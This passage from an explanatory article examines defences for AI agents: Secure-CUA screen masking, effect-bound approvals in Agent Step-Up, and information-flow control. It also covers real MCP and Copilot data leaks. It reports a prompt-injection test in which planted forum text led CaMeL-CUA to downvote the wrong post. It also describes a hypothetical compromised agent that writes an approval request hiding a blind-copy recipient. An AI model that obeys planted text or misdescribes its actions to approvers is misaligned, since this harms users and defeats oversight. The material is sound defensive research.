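emit(Type("Description field", text))
```

The target has to be fixed text in the program, so the review can't replace it. Programs can also branch, for example by opening an author's page only if the name matches. Untrusted content can then determine which branch runs but can't add a new one. Unlike ACE, which plans the whole task in advance, Secure-CUA writes a new program for each action and can adapt to what the trusted parts of the page show.

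Secure-CUA can copy the review because the text never returns to the model that chooses actions. UCM's fixed answer types can't carry free text, so UCM needs the user's approval for a task like this. Under either system, the separate model can still give a wrong answer, and Bob's product description could contain a false version of the review.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Masking prevents the advertisement from influencing where the agent clicks, but the agent can still click the wrong field. Choudhary and colleagues assume accurate grounding, so their guarantee doesn't cover honest misclicks. Secure-CUA would reject a click on a heading, because the agent can't type there, but it wouldn't catch a mix-up between the Title and Description fields, because both are editable.

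It also assumes that the application's controls do what their labels say. If a bug in Bob's shop software saved text from the Description field as the title, both equations would still hold. Jones and colleagues list this as a general weakness of agents, which don't verify that a button's function matches its label.

The timing check is fairly thorough. Just before acting, Secure-CUA compares the page's address, the masks and the masked screenshot with those the program was based on. It also compares any region it queried with the version it read. An animated advertisement needn't trigger a false alarm, since its mask covers the animation. But the check would still miss the kettle in the partner's cart until the page showed it.

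Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, divided equally among a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. They ran each task five times with each of three models, making 6,000 runs, none of which contained an attack.

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 55.12% |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% |

These figures show that, on average, the defence only slightly reduces the number of tasks completed. They aren't evidence that it stops attacks; that claim rests on the proof and its assumptions. The effect on task completion also varied widely. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA did 20.4 percentage points better than the undefended agent on the shop's administration pages, while with Claude Opus 5 it did up to 13.4 points worse on one of the sites. A task took about seven minutes with the defence, roughly three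 times as long as without it.

CaMeL-CUA writes a single program for the whole task and can't revise it, which probably explains much of its low score. It also used the older GPT-5 for planning throughout. More important here, it is vulnerable because it finds buttons on the unmasked page. In one forum task, text planted by Choudhary and colleagues caused it to downvote another post instead of upvoting the right one in four of five runs. The program still specified the correct button each time. Five runs of one task can't establish a general success rate, but they show that a fixed program isn't enough protection if an attacker can influence where its clicks land.

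### Approving one exact action

A permission layer can also ask for the user's approval before an important action. This helps only if the user sees the real action and the system then carries out that same action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) calls the link between an approval and a particular action *effect binding*.

In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, but the agent is compromised and adds a blind copy to another address. If the agent writes the approval request, it can describe the email to the boss accurately and leave out the copy. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved this request. They all refused when shown a card built from the actual call, with both recipients in the title.

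Their own system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), works through a gateway on a separate computer. The gateway turns the agent's tool call into a standard description that includes every argument and recipient, and computes a digest of it. The user's phone then shows a card based on that description, and the agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that contains the digest. The gateway then carries out the stored call once and rejects any altered version the agent sends later.

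This is close to Hardy's idea of a capability, because the approval both identifies the action and authorises it. Many existing tools lack this property. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure binding in eight approval mechanisms from agent toolkits, and four of them allowed the action to change after approval.

They compared nine designs, using simulated approvers instead of people:

| Design | What the user sees or does | Main result |
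|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | Attacks succeed by construction |
| Confirmation in the chat | Answers in a channel the agent can also use | Attacks succeed by construction |
| Card written by the agent | The agent's description, on a separate device | 54% of attacks with a false description succeed |
| Unbound approval | Approves a session or run | Changing the action after approval always works |
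| One-time code | Enters a code that isn't tied to an action | Changing the action after approval always works |
| Payee and amount only | Signs these two details | 20% of attacks succeed, against 6% with ASU's full card |
| Full card on the agent's computer | All details, without a second device | Nearly the same as ASU |
| ASU | All details on a phone, plus the agent's explanation | 3% of attacks with a false description succeed |
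| ASU without the explanation | All details on a phone | 5% succeed even if the approver believes whatever the agent writes |

The percentages assume approvers with different habits, so they don't form a ranking. ASU's 3% assumes an approver who compares the whole card with the task. If the approver instead believes the agent's explanation whenever it is visible, 54% of the attacks succeed, and ASU does no better than a card written by the agent. A second device should help mainly when the display of the agent's computer is compromised. The experiments never included that case, so the phone made almost no difference.

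Across a larger set of examples, the 15 language models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the full card. With the full card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the figure would be about 2%. These results don't measure how often people would notice an extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues also found that flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time despite ASU's limits.

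### Who vouches for the described effect

ASU's card describes a call, although the word "effect" suggests more. The gateway gets the tool's name, its arguments and their types from a schema, and a policy file classifies the tool as one that reads, writes, sends, pays and so on. The gateway doesn't observe what the application does with the call. The experiments measured success with a simulated ledger, so they didn't test whether a real tool might do something its schema leaves out.

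In the earlier notes search, the gateway might not ask the user at all if the policy classifies `search_notes` as a read. If it does ask, the card shows the query "redundancy Priya Shah" but not that the search will be recorded in a log everyone at the company can open. The manager approves, the phone signs, and the gateway sends exactly the approved call. In terms of the coverage condition, the signature protects R(c) from alteration, but T(c) still includes the log entry.

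Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that the gateway carries out only what the user approved. The proof assumes, among other things, that users decide from the card's trusted fields and that the approval page shows the right card. It also treats the description as the effect, so an application can do more than the description says without violating the property that was proved. ASU also keeps a signed receipt that others can verify. If the manager later complained about the log, the receipt would prove that her phone had approved the search, but not that anyone had told her about the log.

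The researchers take as a model European payment rules, which require an approval code to be tied to the amount and payee that the payer sees. That works well for a bank, because the bank displays the payment and carries it out. ASU's gateway can come close to matching this for files on its own computer, where it follows symbolic links before showing the path. For a calendar or notes service that another company runs, the gateway depends on whoever wrote the schema and the policy. When an agent clicks, there is no call for the gateway to describe, so it would first need a map from the button to its effect.

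## When the application leaks or corrupts data

An application can still leak or corrupt data even if the map is accurate, the click lands on the right button, and the user approves the exact call. AC4A has no check for either problem because Sharma and Grossman trust applications not to cause them.

### Map errors, leaks and corruption

We need one more set to separate these failures from a bad map. Let I(c) be what a call c touches when the application works as its developers intend. As before, T(c) is what c actually touches, R(c) is what the map reports, and G is what the user has granted.

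- A *map error* is a mismatch between R(c) and I(c). For example, the calendar returns whole weeks on purpose, but the map lists only June.
- A *leak* occurs when a call reveals something outside I(c). For example, a bug makes the calendar return a stranger's events along with the user's own.
- *Corruption* occurs when the application stores or returns wrong data. For example, the calendar returns the right event with the wrong time.

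Under-reporting and leaks both break the coverage condition but need different repairs. Under-reporting is an error in the map, so whoever maintains the map can fix it without changing the calendar. Rewriting the map doesn't help with a leak between customers, because an accurate map of the faulty call would have to list every customer's events. The layer would then block the call for everyone, since no user can grant access to a stranger's calendar.

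An application can corrupt data without breaking the coverage condition. If the user has granted read access to June and the calendar returns June's events with the wrong times, T(c), R(c) and G can all be identical, because these sets record which data a call touches, not whether the data are correct.

Leaks are also harder to find by testing than corrupted data. A tester could catch a map that gets the dates wrong by using one account with one event per day. To catch a leak between customers, the tester would also have to fill a second account and look for its events in the first.

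### The weekly event

These definitions help with Sharma and Grossman's example, in which an agent allowed to read only this week's events can learn something about next week from an event labelled "weekly".

Calendars commonly store a repeating event as a single record with a rule, such as "every Monday at 10", and calculate the dates from it. An agent with permission to read only this week's events therefore reads the same record for this week's meeting as it would for next week's. Whether it has read too much depends on what the developers meant the permission to include.

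| What happens | Type of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the rule, which the developers meant to include | Map error, if the rule counts as data about next week | Require permission for later weeks |
| The agent reads the rule, which the developers meant to leave out | Leak | Remove the rule from the reply |
| The agent sees a meeting every Monday in June and guesses that there will be one in July | None | None, short of hiding June |
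| The agent changes this week's meeting, and the calendar changes the whole series by design | Map error, if the map lists only this week | Require write permission for later weeks |
| The same, but the calendar should have changed only one meeting | Corruption | Fix the calendar |

The rule should probably count as data about next week, because it states when next week's meeting will take place. A guess based on past Mondays is different, because it may be wrong and the agent has read only records it was allowed to read. Sharma and Grossman treat the case as out of scope, which is reasonable for guesses but less so for a field that the application could leave out. If it did, an agent without permission for later weeks could still read this week's meeting.

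There is less to debate when the agent changes something. If a call moves a meeting scheduled for next week, it has changed next week's calendar, whatever one thinks about inference.

### Asana in May and June 2025

Asana sells software that teams use to manage projects and tasks. On 1 May 2025, it released an MCP server that let customers search and manage their Asana data from AI programs such as ChatGPT. The server had a bug, apparently from the start, that could show one organisation's data to users at another.

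UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes the notice that Asana sent to customers. Together with the status updates in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), it gives this sequence:

| Date | What Asana did |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Released the server |
| 4 June | Found the bug and, according to the notice, took the server down |
| 5 June | Announced "maintenance" on its status page |
| 16 June | Acknowledged a bug on the status page and notified customers |
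| 17 June | Put the server back into operation |

For eleven days, then, a customer who checked the status page would have seen only that the server was undergoing maintenance.

The notice described the exposed data as "projects, teams, tasks, and other Asana objects" within the permissions of the person using the server. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* adds that this could include discussions and uploaded files. Asana told BleepingComputer that the bug affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers. That figure may overstate how many customers had their data seen, because Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server. There was no sign that attackers had exploited the bug, or that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

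Asana fixed the code and reset every connection to the server, so customers had to reconnect manually. It offered them logs to help determine whether data had crossed between accounts. It also asked them to review what they had recently accessed through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else.

Jessica Lyons reported in The Register that Asana didn't explain the coding error at the time. In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), the commentator Lee Neely attributes the exposure to "incomplete access control enforcement", meaning that users could access other customers' data if it was of a type they were allowed to see. His explanation fits the notice, but it is an outsider's interpretation.

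### What the customer's permission layer would have seen

A design agency employee named Ana might let her agent read the agency's tasks in Asana. When the agent asks for all tasks due this week, a bug like Asana's could cause the reply to include tasks from a law firm.

- I(c) = {(agency's tasks, read)}
- R(c) = {(agency's tasks, read)}
- G = {(agency's tasks, read)}
- T(c) = {(agency's tasks, read), (law firm's tasks, read)}

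The layer approves the request because R(c) lies within G. It would approve every other request of this kind too, since none of them mentions the law firm. The map also correctly describes how Asana is supposed to work.

The law firm can't protect itself with its own permission layer, because that layer checks what the firm's agents do and Ana's agent doesn't go through it. Ana's agent would still receive every task even if the firm denied its own agents access to all of them.

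If a user had granted access only to certain project IDs, the layer would refuse an agent's request for a stranger's project by ID. But Ana's grant covers all of the agency's tasks, and a search doesn't specify which records it will return.

The layer could do better by checking replies as well as requests, since the data an agent reads can pass through the layer before the agent sees it. If every task carried the ID of the organisation that owned it, Ana's layer could discard the law firm's tasks. A similar check on dates would remove the July events from a calendar reply that should contain only June. These checks work only if the application labels its records correctly, and they come too late for calls that change data. The law firm would also have to rely on Ana's agency, and every other Asana customer, to run them.

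### Three cases from 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using a company's emails and documents, and companies can set a policy that keeps sensitive material away from it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a rule that excludes every email, Office document and PDF labelled "Confidential". On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was processing emails with that label anyway. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

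The bug does not seem to have affected other folders, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that a sent email may contain the whole conversation, including messages the user received. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. According to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*, the bug may have affected confidential emails from before 20 February.

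In this leak, unlike Asana's, the people who asked Copilot about the emails could probably read them already, because the emails were in their own folders. The policy was meant to keep the emails from the AI system, but it failed to do so for two folders. The customers had labelled their emails and written a suitable rule, but the fault was in Microsoft's code, so they couldn't have fixed it by changing either.

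A fault in shared code can put many applications at risk at once. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises five security advisories that the maintainers of MCP's official TypeScript toolkit published on 20 October 2026. One serious flaw, in versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the server package, could send a response meant for one client to another when the server ran over HTTP. To fix it, developers had to install the new version and also change their own code. Users can't easily tell whether the developers of a connected application have done both.

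Mittwald, a German web host, had a more damaging leak. Its MCP server let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, the platform on which they manage their websites. The attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October, then behaved like an ordinary customer for several days (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Mittwald*). On 27 October, the attacker registered a new account and exploited the flaw within minutes. By the time Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the server off, the attacker had compromised 56 customer projects.

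In *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, Martin (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP libraries. The attacker's first test came a day after the TypeScript advisories, but the timing doesn't show a connection.

The attacker used the server to read customers' session tokens. A leaked token is worse than a leaked task because whoever holds it can act as the user. They can contact the application directly, bypassing the customer's permission layer, so even careful limits on the customer's own agent make no difference. Cornelißen advises everyone who has used the server since 27 October to replace their keys, SSH access and other credentials.

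### A wrong balance and a permitted payment

Corrupted data can cause harm even when nothing private leaks. Suppose a user tells an agent, "On the 28th, pay anything over 2,000 dollars in my checking account towards my car loan." The user lets the agent read the balance and make one loan payment of up to 1,000 dollars.

The account holds 2,150 dollars, so the agent should pay 150. But the banking application has counted a 500-dollar deposit twice and returns a balance of 2,650.

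1. The agent asks for the balance. The call needs read access, which the user has granted.
2. The agent subtracts 2,000 from 2,650 and gets 650.
3. It asks to pay 650 dollars towards the loan. The payment is under the limit, so the layer allows it.
4. The account now holds 1,500 dollars. When the rent of 1,900 dollars falls due on the 1st, the user is 400 short.

The agent followed its instructions, and the layer enforced the permissions correctly. A defence against prompt injection would have found no hostile text to remove. A confirmation prompt would have shown the correct amount and payee, and a user who checked the balance in the same application would have seen the same wrong figure. With a lower limit, such as 200 dollars, the layer would have refused the payment, but the user would then have had to approve larger payments in months when there really was more to spare.

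Wrong balances have caused serious harm even when no AI agents were involved. British Post Office branches did their accounts on a system called Horizon, and bugs in it made some branches appear short of money. Many of the subpostmasters who ran them covered these shortfalls with their own money, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of others. Subpostmasters often protested that the figures were wrong, but an agent that treats the application's reply as fact would have less reason to object.

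A leak can also corrupt the data the recipient relies on. If Bob's agent asks a calendar server for his June events and the server sends Alice's instead, Alice's data has leaked and Bob's agent is working from the wrong calendar. It may then book a meeting when Alice is free but Bob is busy.

### How an agent spreads the damage

Each Friday, Ana's agent reads tasks from Asana and writes a summary of the agency's work, which it posts in the agency's chat and emails to a client. When the law firm's tasks appear in Asana's reply, the agent may include them in the summary. The layer approves each step because Ana has allowed the agent to read tasks, post messages and email this client.

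A person writing the summary would probably notice an unfamiliar project and leave it out, but an agent might include it, especially if the names look plausible. Asana could switch off its server, but that would not remove the text from the chat or the client's inbox. This is why Neely advised Asana's customers to review AI-generated summaries and answers as well as their logs. TechRadar also passed on advice to pause automatic reconnections and pipelines.

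False data can spread the same way and become harder to recognise. Suppose the banking agent records the balance of 2,650 dollars in the user's budget spreadsheet. A second agent, asked a week later whether the user can afford a holiday, may check both the bank and the spreadsheet and find that they agree. The spreadsheet's figure came from the bank, so the match is not independent evidence, though it looks like it.

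Correcting the bank's error wouldn't correct the spreadsheet or cancel a holiday the agent had booked. To undo the damage, someone would need a record of where each figure came from and what the agent did with it.

### Credentials that the server checks

The most direct protection against leaks is for the server to give each user a credential that works only for that user's data. But this works only if the server enforces the credential's limits. If Neely's reading of the Asana bug is right, users had credentials for their own organisation, but the server failed to restrict them to that organisation's data.

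An MCP server usually gets its data from a database or API, and a second check there would make such a bug less dangerous. If the server connects with a single powerful credential, one missing check can expose every customer's data. If it passes on each user's own credential instead, the database or API can refuse a request for another customer's data even when the server has let it through. It isn't clear which design Asana used.

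*One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, by the network and security company Akamai, explains that MCP leaves this choice to developers. Akamai's researchers used an automated tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in those of three widely used projects. The low number is somewhat reassuring, but an automated review can miss flaws. One of the three, the server for the Apache Doris database, verified each user's token, assigned the user a clearance level and had a component to validate every query. It still had an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip database commands into ordinary input. A database account with few privileges limits what such commands can do.

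Servers also have to check which service a credential was issued for. Another of the October advisories concerned servers that accepted tokens issued for a different service. A user might give an agent a token for a harmless service without realising that it also worked on a more sensitive one. Here too, developers had to do more than install the update, because they also had to change a setting.

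### Labels that travel with the data

*Information-flow control* is meant to limit the spread of sensitive or corrupted data. It attaches labels to data, carries the labels along when a program combines or copies the data, and checks them before the data goes anywhere else.

A *confidentiality* label records who may see a piece of data, and combined data takes the strictest label among its parts. If Ana's agent combines a public press release with an internal task, the result is internal. An *integrity* label records how far to trust the data, and combined data is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part.

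CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies this to agents. As in ACE, a language model writes a program without reading untrusted data. A separate interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares these records with a security policy. Fides, which Microsoft researchers published the same year, labels the agent's messages and tool results. When a result contains untrusted or secret material, Fides can store it in a variable that the planning model can pass on without reading.

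In Ana's case, the system would probably label everything from Asana as internal to the agency. It would then stop the agent from emailing the law firm's tasks to the client, which would be an improvement. But the label would be wrong, because the tasks belong to the law firm, and the agent could still post them in the agency's chat. A more precise label would have to come from Asana, whose software had just failed to keep the two organisations' data separate.

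The rule would also block the Friday summary, because it contains internal information that Ana wants to send the client. Someone has to approve an exception, and if Ana approves it without noticing the law firm's project, the leaked tasks go out with the summary.

Even correct labels don't protect data if the software ignores them. Copilot's customers had marked their emails as confidential, but the software ignored the label in two folders. An information-flow system needs to read the labels wherever data enters, or it will treat confidential data as ordinary.

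These systems do little about corruption. The false balance comes from the user's own bank, so it would normally have a high integrity label. A policy that allows only payments based on trustworthy data would let the agent pay the 650 dollars. Marking the bank as untrustworthy would stop this payment but also the correct one.

*Capability tracking* is a related technique for agents that write programs. A program needs a capability, such as a reference to a mail service, before it can send anything, and the compiler tracks which parts of the program can use it. The programming language Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking that does this. A developer could require that code that handles Asana tasks has no capability to send mail. If the agent then wrote a program that emailed the tasks from inside that code, the compiler would reject it before it ran.

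This catches the mistake early and doesn't require a label on every task. But someone still has to decide which data to protect and where the finished summary may go. The compiler also can't distinguish the law firm's tasks from the agency's, or a wrong balance from a right one.

### Reading back after writing

An agent can catch some corruption by reading data back after it writes. For example, after adding a meeting at 3 p.m. on 29 June, it can retrieve the meeting from the calendar and compare the date, time and guests with what it entered. If the calendar has stored 4 p.m., the agent can correct the time or tell the user.

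Under AC4A, an agent that may only add calendar events can't check whether they were saved correctly, because that requires read permission. The permission layer could check instead and report only whether the saved event matches the one the agent submitted, without giving the agent access to the rest of the calendar.

Even if the data an agent reads back matches what it entered, the application may have stored it incorrectly. If a calendar adds an hour when it saves an event and subtracts an hour when it shows the event to its creator, the agent will see 3 p.m. while the guests see 4 p.m. Checking the event another way, such as by looking at a guest's invitation, would reveal the error.

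Reading back doesn't help with the car loan, because the balance was already wrong before the agent wrote anything. The agent would have to check the balance before using it, perhaps by adding the month's transactions to the opening balance. That would catch the error if the application had counted the deposit twice in the total but listed it once. If the deposit was also listed twice, the sum would match and the agent would pay 650 dollars anyway.
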